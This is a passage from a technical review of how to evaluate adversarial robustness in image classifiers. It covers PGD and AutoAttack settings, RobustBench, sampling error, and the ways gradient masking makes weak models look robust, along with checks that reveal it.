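### The settings of one attack

The smaller the steps, the more of them an attack needs. With *T* steps of size α, no colour value can move further than α*T*, and from a random start it may have to cross the whole allowed range, which is 2ε wide. Crossing it takes 20 steps if each is a tenth of the budget, ε, as in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), or eight steps if each is a quarter, as in Durgule. An evaluator who took 20 steps of a hundredth of the budget would search only a small region around the starting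 point and could easily mistake a fragile model for a robust one.

Longer steps search the allowed perturbations faster but overshoot peaks in the loss. Croce and Hein tried seven fixed step sizes, from a hundredth of the perturbation budget to twice the budget, on four well-known robust networks. Even after 1,000 steps, no fixed size reached as high a loss as Auto-PGD, which shortens its steps as it runs.

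Restarts help when each run has a reasonable chance of success. Suppose an adversarial example exists and a single run finds it 20% of the time. Five independent runs will all miss it 33% of the time, and 20 runs will all miss it about 1% of the time. If the chance is close to zero because the loss gives the search no useful direction, even hundreds of restarts will help little, and it is better to change the loss or the target.

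Croce and Hein compared these two uses of computing time by running Auto-PGD with the DLR loss both untargeted, with five random restarts, and targeted, once for each of nine target categories. On CIFAR and ImageNet models, the targeted version found more errors in 35 of 36 cases. The difference was usually a few percentage points, but on one CIFAR-10 model robust accuracy fell from 48.4% to 35.9%. On most models for handwritten digits, the untargeted version did slightly better.

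### Has the attack converged?

A plot of robust accuracy against the number of steps helps show whether an attack has run for long enough. The evaluator counts an image as misclassified from the first step at which the attack succeeds, so the curve never rises. If it is still falling at the last step, a longer attack would find more errors. The evaluator can also double the number of steps and check whether robust accuracy falls.

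The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% after one attack step, 50.0% after seven and 45.8% after 20. The last 13 steps still removed 4.2 points, about a third of a point each, so these figures alone gave no reason to think that accuracy had stopped falling. Croce and Hein later measured 44.0% on a released version of the network, using a stronger set of attacks.

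Auto-PGD needs a separate run for each point on the curve because it sets its step sizes according to the total number of steps. With more steps, it explores for longer, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. The first 50 steps of a 1,000-step run are therefore weaker than a complete 50-step run.

Plotting accuracy is better than plotting the average loss. Durgule recorded every step of PGD on 3,000 correctly classified images per model and found that two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves but substantially different robust accuracies. The step at which each image was first misclassified distinguished the networks much more clearly. The loss levelled off before the 20th step, which suggests that 20 steps were enough for these small networks and clothing pictures, but larger models may need more.

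A curve can also flatten because the attack is stuck. One network in Croce and Hein's study had 81.3% clean accuracy and still had 79.7% accuracy after 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Almost every entry of its gradient had rounded to zero, so more steps would not have corrected the figure. With the targeted DLR loss, the same algorithm reduced accuracy to 41.2%.

### A curve over many budgets

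Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy when the perturbation budget ε is zero and falls as ε grows, so a result at one ε is a single point on a curve. The standard budgets are conventions, and the ranking of two models can change from one budget to another. Croce and Hein tested two versions of JEM, a classifier that also learns to generate images, at two L∞ budgets.

| L∞ budget | JEM-0 | JEM-10 |
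|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| 4/255 | 42.6% | 48.0% |
| 8/255 | 6.4% | 9.9% |

JEM-0 leads JEM-10 by 1.8 points on clean images but trails it by 5.4 points at 4/255. By 8/255 both models' accuracy has nearly collapsed and the gap has narrowed to 3.6 points. The last row alone would show that both models are weak at 8/255, but not that JEM-10 still classifies almost half the images correctly at 4/255.

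The curve also provides a check on the attack. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. If the measured figure rises, the attack at the larger budget has missed some adversarial examples.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune attack settings for each model. It runs four attacks in a fixed order.

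| Order | Attack | Work on each image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | One untargeted run of 100 steps |
| 2 | Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of nine targets |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | 100 steps for each of nine targets |
| 4 | Square Attack | One run of up to 5,000 queries |

The targets are the nine wrong categories with the highest scores on the original image. Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Changing the order would therefore affect the running time but, apart from some randomness, not the score. An image that survives all four attacks requires about 1,900 gradient computations and several thousand further runs of the network, while an image that the first attack succeeds on requires at most 100 gradient computations, so testing a robust model takes much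 longer than testing a weak one. A full run on one robust CIFAR-10 network took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

The per-image rule matters because attacks with similar overall scores may succeed on different images. If two attacks each leave a model with 60% accuracy but fool it on entirely different images, it classifies only 20% of images correctly under both. Averaging the two scores would give 60% and hide half of the errors.

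Some of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results show how differently the four parts can behave. The table compares Mądry and colleagues' network with three later defences. The level-set network is the one whose gradients rounded to zero. Bilateral adversarial training alters the images and labels during training. The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest values in each layer, which makes its output jump as the image changes.

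| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Level sets | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

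On the first network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other. On k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack, usually the weakest of the four, found the most. An evaluator who chose one attack in advance could have badly misjudged any of the last three defences.

### The re-evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. Of the classifiers, 49 were deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image. For 48 of them, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight.

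In the one exception, the original evaluation had used PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or up to 36,000 gradient computations per image, and lowered the model's accuracy to 52.81%. AutoAttack lowered it to 52.84% with about a twentieth as many computations. On this model, varying the losses and targets worked almost as well as running many more restarts.

The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable attack in the set. By itself it gave a lower figure than the original paper for 45 of the 49 models, and it was always less than 12 points worse than the best single attack. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the loss most papers relied on, gave a lower figure for only 21 models and was up to 89 points worse than the best attack. Square Attack gave a lower figure for only 17, but these included all nine models for handwritten digits.

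Croce and Hein also tested nine classifiers that involve randomness. They averaged 20 gradients at each step to reduce the noise, and left out FAB because the images it produces lie so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can return them to the correct class. All nine classifiers scored lower than their papers had reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. JEM-10's score fell from 47.6% to 9.9% at 8/255.

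These corrections changed the ranking of defences as well as their scores. Bilateral adversarial training beat the network of Mądry and colleagues by 11.6 points in the original papers' results, but trailed it by 14.7 under AutoAttack. The weaker original evaluations had overestimated the robustness of the Mądry network by 3 points and that of bilateral adversarial training by 29, and this difference accounts for the entire apparent gain.

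Some research teams did not reply to requests for their models or could not supply them, so the sample was not random and the results don't give an exact rate of overestimation for the whole field. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench and its rules

Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack as the common test for RobustBench, a public ranking. They run the evaluation themselves instead of copying figures from papers. An entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained model, although the organisers may temporarily list a team's own AutoAttack result as unverified. They also mark models trained on extra data, which gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.

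The benchmark excludes three kinds of classifier on which a fixed set of attacks is likely to fail. The first is models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round pixel values to a few levels before processing the image. Gradient attacks can't use a zero gradient to choose how to change the image, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker. The second is randomised models. Their output for the same image can change from one run to the next, so even the definition of robust accuracy would have to change. The third is models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, because computing a gradient through that process is difficult or takes an extremely large amount of computation.

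Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests become available. A network trained with an auxiliary task will usually satisfy all three rules, because it can classify images without the extra output layer.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness even of a model that meets the rules. The k-winners-take-all network had a robust accuracy of 18.5% under AutoAttack, but running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one reduced this to 7.4%. Because of this case, AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient attacks. RobustBench treats attacks designed for a particular defence as complementary to AutoAttack, and aims to list the best known estimate of each model's robust accuracy, whichever attack it comes from.

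The benchmark has grown considerably since 2021. The table compares the number of entries Croce and colleagues reported that year with the figures in Bunzel's 2026 survey. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 categories.

| Leaderboard | Budget | Entries, 2021 | Entries, 2026 | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 63 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% |
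| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.5 | 18 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 8/255 | 14 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 4/255 | 6 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% |

The means include many old models, so they understate what the best methods achieve. The leading CIFAR-10 L∞ model scores 75.28%, almost 22 points above the mean for that setting. It uses MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network to make it more robust.

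A model's leaderboard rank is less stable than its score. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, while Bunzel ranks the MeanSparse model first. Wang and Bunzel probably consulted the leaderboard at different times, which is a good reason to quote a score and its date instead of a rank.

### Robustness in more than one norm

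RobustBench ranks L∞ and L2 models separately because each budget allows changes that the other forbids, and a model that scores well under one may not score well under the other.

A stricter evaluation applies AutoAttack's per-image rule across norms, counting an image only if the model withstands the attacks in every norm. Suppose a model has 70% robust accuracy in each of two norms. Its average is 70% whichever images it fails on, but its joint score is 70% if it fails on the same images in both norms and 40% if the failures do not overlap.

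*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. It also summarises MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each, or 180 combinations per model. Under the most damaging combination, the models did worse than random guessing, even where average scores had improved. The worst-case score depends on the strengths included, since a large enough change to an image will defeat any classifier. Still, the result shows that a good average, or a good score in one norm, can establish little about other kinds of attack.

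### Stronger and cheaper tests

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable. Researchers have still looked for better combinations of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) kept AutoAttack's component attacks as building blocks but chose the combination by automatic search rather than by hand.

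Other work changes the attacks themselves. In the margin loss, one of the two logits can have a much larger gradient than the other, which can send the search in a poor direction. Talluri cites the Margin Decomposition attack, which addresses this imbalance and outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

Screening methods are designed for speed. The Robustness Diagnostic Index estimates robustness from how well a network separates the categories internally, without running an attack, and is about 30 times faster than PGD. In Talluri's tests, its rankings agreed with AutoAttack's with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. A correlation of 0.81 means that the two methods order about one pair of models in ten differently. That may be good enough for choosing which models to test properly, but not for confirming a small gain. The index's developers validated it only on convolutional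 networks, which process images through small local filters.

To save computing time, Wang dropped FAB from AutoAttack, cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40 and used a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images. According to Wang, the scores are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard because the shorter attack misses some borderline images. Wang's figure for the classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues is 74.1%, compared with the 73.71% they reported.

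Leaving out FAB usually weakens an evaluation only slightly. In Croce and Hein's results, it was the best single attack on only five of the 49 deterministic models, and it beat the targeted DLR attack on those five by at most 2.4 points. But nobody can know in advance whether a new defence will be one of these exceptions.

Wang argues that the half-point error does not affect comparisons, since every model faces the same settings. This is true only if the shorter attack overestimates every model's robustness equally. That assumption is risky here because Wang's method replaces the final layer of a robust network with one whose gradients are unreliable. Wang recognises the problem and adds attacks on substitute models.

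### How many images are enough?

Testing fewer images saves time in proportion, but it makes the score less precise. If *p* is the measured robust accuracy on *N* randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

The margin is widest at 50% accuracy, where it takes these values:

| Test images | 95% margin at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
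| 2,500 | ±2.0 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many images. The formula covers only the random choice of images. It doesn't account for a weak attack or for variation between training runs of the same method. AutoAttack's randomness matters much less, since repeated runs on four RobustBench models gave scores with standard deviations below 0.02 points.

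Sampling also makes Wang's explanation of the half-point rise less certain. For a model with about 74% robust accuracy, the score on a random quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set can easily be 1.5 points above or below the score on the full set. The choice of images could therefore account for the whole rise or hide a larger effect of the shorter attack.

Comparing two models on the same images is more precise than comparing them on separate samples. Some images are easy for both models and others are hard for both, and these cancel out in the comparison. Only the images on which the models differ affect the result. Let *b* be the share of images that only the new model classifies correctly under attack, and *c* the share that only the old one does. Then

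$$\text{gain} = b-c, \qquad \text{95\% margin} \approx 1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Wang's method raised the score of Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier from 74.1% to 76.4% on 2,500 images. Both models faced attacks on the same images, so the margin of error on the 2.3-point gain depends on how often their results differed. If they differed on 6% of the images, the margin would be ±1.0 points, and the gain would be clearly larger than the sampling error. A low rate of disagreement is plausible because the modified model keeps most of the original network unchanged. If the two scores had come from separate samples, the margin would be ±2.4 points, and chance alone could explain the gain.

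Wang's smallest gain, 0.4 points on CIFAR-100, is a net difference of 10 images out of 2,500. It would exceed the 95% margin only if the two models differed on no more than about 26 images. Readers can check this only if researchers publish the number of images on which each model alone succeeded, as well as the two accuracy figures.

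## How can gradient masking make a weak model look robust?

Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget but the model's gradients don't lead an attack to them. The model can then score well against PGD even when its decision boundary lies very close to the images. Longer attacks that follow the same gradients and larger test sets cannot correct that score.

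### Defences that break their own gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied this problem in nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they call masking that follows directly from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three kinds.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives the image. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so the gradient at 100 is zero. Raising the value from 100 to 105 changes the network's input from 96 to 112, but PGD misses this because it relies on the gradient.

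Thermometer encoding, one of the ICLR defences, has the same weakness. It turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, which changes only when the value crosses a threshold. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers wrote a special attack for the encoded images, which left an ordinarily trained network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step function with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 0%.

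Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices while classifying. One ICLR defence resizes each image to a random size and pads it with zeros at random positions. A step that raises the loss for one placement may lower it for the next, so a single gradient is a noisy estimate of the average gradient. Averaging the gradients from ten independent runs cuts the noise to less than a third. Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0% with an attack over many random choices, which its designers had called "computationally impossible". Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that masking is often the main source of apparent robustness in defences that inject noise into a network.

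Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs a network many times in sequence, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes. A hundred factors of 0.8 give about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.25 give about 5 × 10⁹. PixelDefend, the image-cleaning defence that Uesato and colleagues re-tested, has this problem because it applies a generative network repeatedly. The classifier behind it is still fragile, and the cleaned image is still close to the attacked one. Defences that clean images with diffusion models, a newer kind of generative network, can fail in a similar way. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the robustness of these defences collapsed once the attacker computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly.

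Seven of the nine ICLR defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially, under the original papers' threat models. The table lists the four defences that have clear figures for before and after the new attacks. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Defence | Kind of masking | Accuracy claimed | After the new attack |
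|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations such as quilting | Shattered and stochastic | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | 46% | 9% |

Of the other three, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network fell to 0% accuracy. A method for detecting adversarial examples fell to 5%, though its designers said they had not meant it as a defence. The attack only partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, which resembles PixelDefend and kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not disprove their claims.

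Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. A network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave 47%. The combined network had been trained against its designers' weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

### Saturated outputs and the scaling example

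Large logits alone can mask an ordinary network's gradients. Suppose a network gives three categories the logits 7, 2 and 1, and the first category is correct. Multiplying the network's logits by 22 on every image changes these to 154, 44 and 22. The order of the logits never changes, so both versions classify every possible image the same way and have the same true robust accuracy.

The softmax computation usually begins by subtracting the largest logit from all of them and taking exponentials. In the original network, this gives the correct category a term of 1 and the others $e^{-5}$ and $e^{-6}$, or about 0.007 and 0.002. In the scaled network, the gap of 5 has become 110, so the runner-up's term is $e^{-110}$, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. Standard 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a positive number smaller than about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer replaces the runner-up's term and the third category's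 even smaller term with zero, which is called underflow.

Croce and Hein give the gradient of the cross-entropy loss as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of category *i*. In the scaled network $p_y$ is exactly 1 and every other $p_i$ is exactly 0, so the whole gradient is zero. PGD takes the sign of zero, which is zero, and the image stays where it is. With exact arithmetic the gradient would be extremely small but would still have the right signs, and PGD uses only the signs. The apparent robustness comes entirely from rounding.

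The DLR loss doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, so it is the same for both networks:

$$-\frac{7-2}{7-1} \;=\; -\frac{154-44}{154-22} \;\approx\; -0.83 .$$

PGD with DLR would therefore follow the same path against both and, rounding aside, find the same errors.

Cross-entropy gradients become unreliable long before the logit gap reaches 110. Beyond a gap of about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $p_y$ to 1, so the gradient loses the part that lowers the correct logit and keeps only the part that raises the wrong ones. In the example, multiplying the logits by 4 would be enough to cause this.

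*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces the failure of cross-entropy attacks to rounding and underflow errors. To reduce these errors, the paper divides the logits by the current logit gap, treated as a constant, and multiplies them by a chosen number *t*, so the gap is always *t* when the attack computes the loss. For a network with two categories, the useful part of the gradient is then proportional to $t/(1+e^{t})$, which is largest when *t* is about 1.28 and practically zero when *t* is 110. The paper reports stronger attacks with this rescaled cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR.

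Croce and Hein observed the effect of scale on the level-set defence whose gradients had rounded to zero. They divided its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 and ran the same cross-entropy PGD each time. Rescaling alone made the estimate of its robustness much more accurate. The choice of loss made the biggest difference for another CIFAR-10 network in their study, whose accuracy was 89.5% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% with targeted DLR.

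### Ballot classifiers with no defence at all

Those networks came from papers about defences, but ordinary training can produce the same numerical failure. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six models, all without defences, to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. They ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles and checked whether the largest entry of the gradient was exactly zero. For one ResNet-20, a common kind of image network, it was zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. A much simpler linear classifier trained on the same images produced no zero gradients.

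The task is easy, and the networks had become extremely confident. On one image, the ResNet-20's two logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The gap of about 98 gives the wrong category a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can store a number this small only in a special reduced-precision form, and many programs and processors treat it as zero. Mahmood and colleagues believe the problem is made more frequent by a less precise number format that their software uses by default to save time.

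They then compared Auto-PGD using cross-entropy with Auto-PGD using the margin loss, leaving out DLR because it needs at least three categories. The table shows robust accuracy for two copies of the ResNet-20, one trained on clearly marked and blank bubbles and the other also trained on borderline marks.

| L∞ budget | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, margin | Borderline marks, cross-entropy | Borderline marks, margin |
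|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace a blank bubble with a completely filled one, so no useful classifier can be robust at that budget. The first network still had a perfect score under the cross-entropy attack. The second network's score rose as the attacker's budget grew, which is impossible for true robust accuracy. A zero gradient means that the attack has not measured robustness, but it does not by itself mean that the model is fragile. The first network was still hard to attack at small budgets with the margin loss.

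### Rugged surfaces and logit pairing

A correct gradient can also mislead an attack, because it only describes how the loss changes very close to the image. The loss may be nearly flat there and rise steeply further away, or it may have many small peaks where PGD gets stuck. The adversarial examples then lie beyond the flat area or on higher peaks. Several training methods have produced loss surfaces like these by accident.

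Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. It adds a penalty to the training loss when a network's logits differ between an image and its attacked version:

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\, D\big(z(x),\, z(x+\delta^*)\big)$$

Here δ* is the change that the training attack found, *D* measures the distance between the two sets of logits, and λ is the penalty's weight. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against targeted attacks with a large L∞ budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

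Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the released model for up to 1,000 steps within the same budget and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. The original code ran PGD for 20 steps, and just increasing this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. Plots of the loss showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's, sometimes with a dip tightly around the image. The attack needed more steps to succeed, but the network was no more robust. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the re-evaluation did not test those figures directly.

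In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own models and also tested two less compute-intensive methods from the same proposal. Clean logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalizes large logits. Both add random noise to the images, but neither uses adversarial examples in training. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 handwritten digits under increasingly strong versions of PGD.

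| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The last column required up to two million gradient computations per image, and few evaluators would have run that many. For some images, only an unusually good starting point led to a loss above 2.3, which guarantees an error when there are ten categories.

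Adversarial logit pairing did much better than the two methods that need less computation. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 16/255, it kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for the better of two forms of adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues therefore say it may add a little real robustness, though they couldn't rule out that the remaining gain also came from a distorted loss surface. On digits, adding it to full adversarial training raised accuracy by 1.4 points under the default attack, which was the weakest, but lowered it by 2.3 points under the strongest.

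### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training can mask gradients if the attack used to generate its training examples is too simple. Single-step training uses FGSM, which takes far less computation than PGD. Training may go well for many passes through the data and then suffer what researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero, sometimes within a single pass, while accuracy against FGSM stays high or even rises.

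Training on FGSM examples can make a weak model look robust because FGSM tests only one altered version of each image, at the end of one full-sized step. The training loss falls if the network classifies that version correctly, even if other versions in the allowed region still fool it. Training can therefore bend the loss surface so that the loss rises partway along the step and falls again by the end. The network then classifies the FGSM image correctly but misclassifies the image an attacker gets by taking half the step. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on large FGSM steps failed in a similar way, with no robustness against PGD.

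Single-step training doesn't always produce a weak model that looks robust. In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter trained a network using single-step attacks from random starting points. Croce and Hein measured its accuracy under AutoAttack at 43.2%, compared with 44.0% for the Mądry network, which was trained with the multi-step attack.

### TRADES and the choice of random seed

Multi-step training can fail too. TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training from 2019, minimizes

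$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean images. The second, weighted by β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one. Like logit pairing, TRADES compares two of the network's outputs with each other. It uses the correct label only in the loss on clean images.

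Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these results:

| Test | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

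Under PGD, the unstable network scores 4.3 points higher than the other, although AutoAttack shows it to be about half as robust. The two runs differ only by chance. If a researcher had added a new component to the unstable run, an evaluation with PGD would have suggested that the component improved both clean and robust accuracy.

The training procedure makes it more likely that a weak model will look robust. Li and colleagues tested the network after every pass through the training data and kept the version with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD. Researchers often choose a version this way, and it favours versions with masked gradients because they score highest on that test.

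The settings greatly affected how often this happened. Li and colleagues called a run unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack, which uses no gradients. The table shows the number of unstable runs out of ten on CIFAR-100, at a learning rate of 0.1. The batch size is the number of images in each training update.

| β | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 | Batch of 512 |
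|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On CIFAR-10, only one of 18 runs was unstable, with a β of 1. In a small test, lowering the learning rate during training, a common practice, removed the problem at β values of 3 and 6, but all three runs with a β of 1 still failed. Their average accuracy was 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't fully trust plain TRADES as a baseline for problems with several categories. Their results support this for small β and many categories, but provide much less support for CIFAR-10. When Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 network from the original TRADES paper, its accuracy was 53.1%, only slightly below the reported 56.4%.

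In one unstable run, the KL term was the likely cause. When the instability began, the weight gradient of that term rose in spikes, while the gradient of the ordinary loss remained fairly steady. In some later passes, the network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones, so the training attack was no longer making the images harder to classify. Some runs recovered without help. In others, adding random noise to a few batches of images restored normal behaviour, and average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%.

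### Why an added loss term can mask gradients

Logit pairing, logit squeezing and TRADES all add a term to the ordinary loss. Training can lower the resulting loss by moving the decision boundary further from the images, but changing the size of the logits or the shape of the loss surface may be easier. An evaluator who uses a weak attack cannot tell which has happened.

Logit pairing adds a penalty meant to make the network treat an image and its attacked version alike, but the penalty also changes the logits directly. According to *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), its main effect is to lower the correct logit of the original image and raise the wrong ones, much as logit squeezing does.

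An auxiliary task could affect the logits less directly, through the layers it shares with the classifier. If predicting distances requires larger values in the last shared layer, the classifier's output layer will turn those values into larger logits unless its weights shrink. The extra task may also lead the designer to train for longer, which can enlarge the logits because cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits of a correctly classified image grow. With two categories, widening the gap between the logits from 5 to 10 lowers the loss from 0.0067 to 0.00005 without changing the predicted category. Either effect could bring the network closer to the saturation in the scaling example.

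The second task could also change the loss surface between training images, where neither loss applies. An auxiliary loss could mask gradients even if it isn't designed to mislead an attacker, as logit squeezing can.

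## Which checks reveal gradient masking?

An evaluator can look for gradient masking without knowing its cause, because some results cannot occur if every attack works properly. An attacker with more information or a larger perturbation budget can do everything a more restricted attacker can, so it should find at least as many errors. If it finds fewer, its attack has missed some adversarial examples.

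### Five warning signs

PGD should find at least as many errors as FGSM, since both follow the gradient and PGD recomputes it after every step. If FGSM finds more, the loss surface may have gradients that point PGD in the wrong direction, or PGD's steps may be too large. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss on a single image at every step. If the loss doesn't move mostly in the attacker's favour, smaller steps may solve the problem.

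Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because anyone with the weights can run a black-box attack too. The unstable TRADES network described earlier clearly failed this check. In the regular TRADES run, Square Attack beat PGD by 0.1 points. Applied strictly, the check would flag that network too, but it is more likely that the ten-step attack was slightly too short. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because similar averages can hide images on which only the black-box attack succeeds. For transfer attacks, they suggest using both the undefended version of the same network and a strong adversarially trained network as substitutes. Randomised models can pass this check despite masked gradients, because they often defeat gradient-free attacks too.

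Random search is so inefficient that it should find almost no errors that PGD misses. Any it does find are strong evidence that the PGD attack is faulty, though finding none does little to show that the attack works. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per image.

Accuracy should fall to zero when the attack's budget is large enough. With an L∞ budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey, so a classifier with ten equally common categories cannot score above 10%. With the full range, accuracy should reach zero, and both ballot networks failed this check under the cross-entropy attack. But a network can pass even if its loss is misleadingly flat near each image, because an attack with a very large budget can start outside the flat area.

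Finally, adding steps or restarts should eventually stop improving the attack. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 small steps, though some defences have needed a million. If accuracy is still falling as steps are added, that doesn't prove masking, since an attack can be too short even on a smooth loss surface. Masking is also still possible once accuracy levels off.

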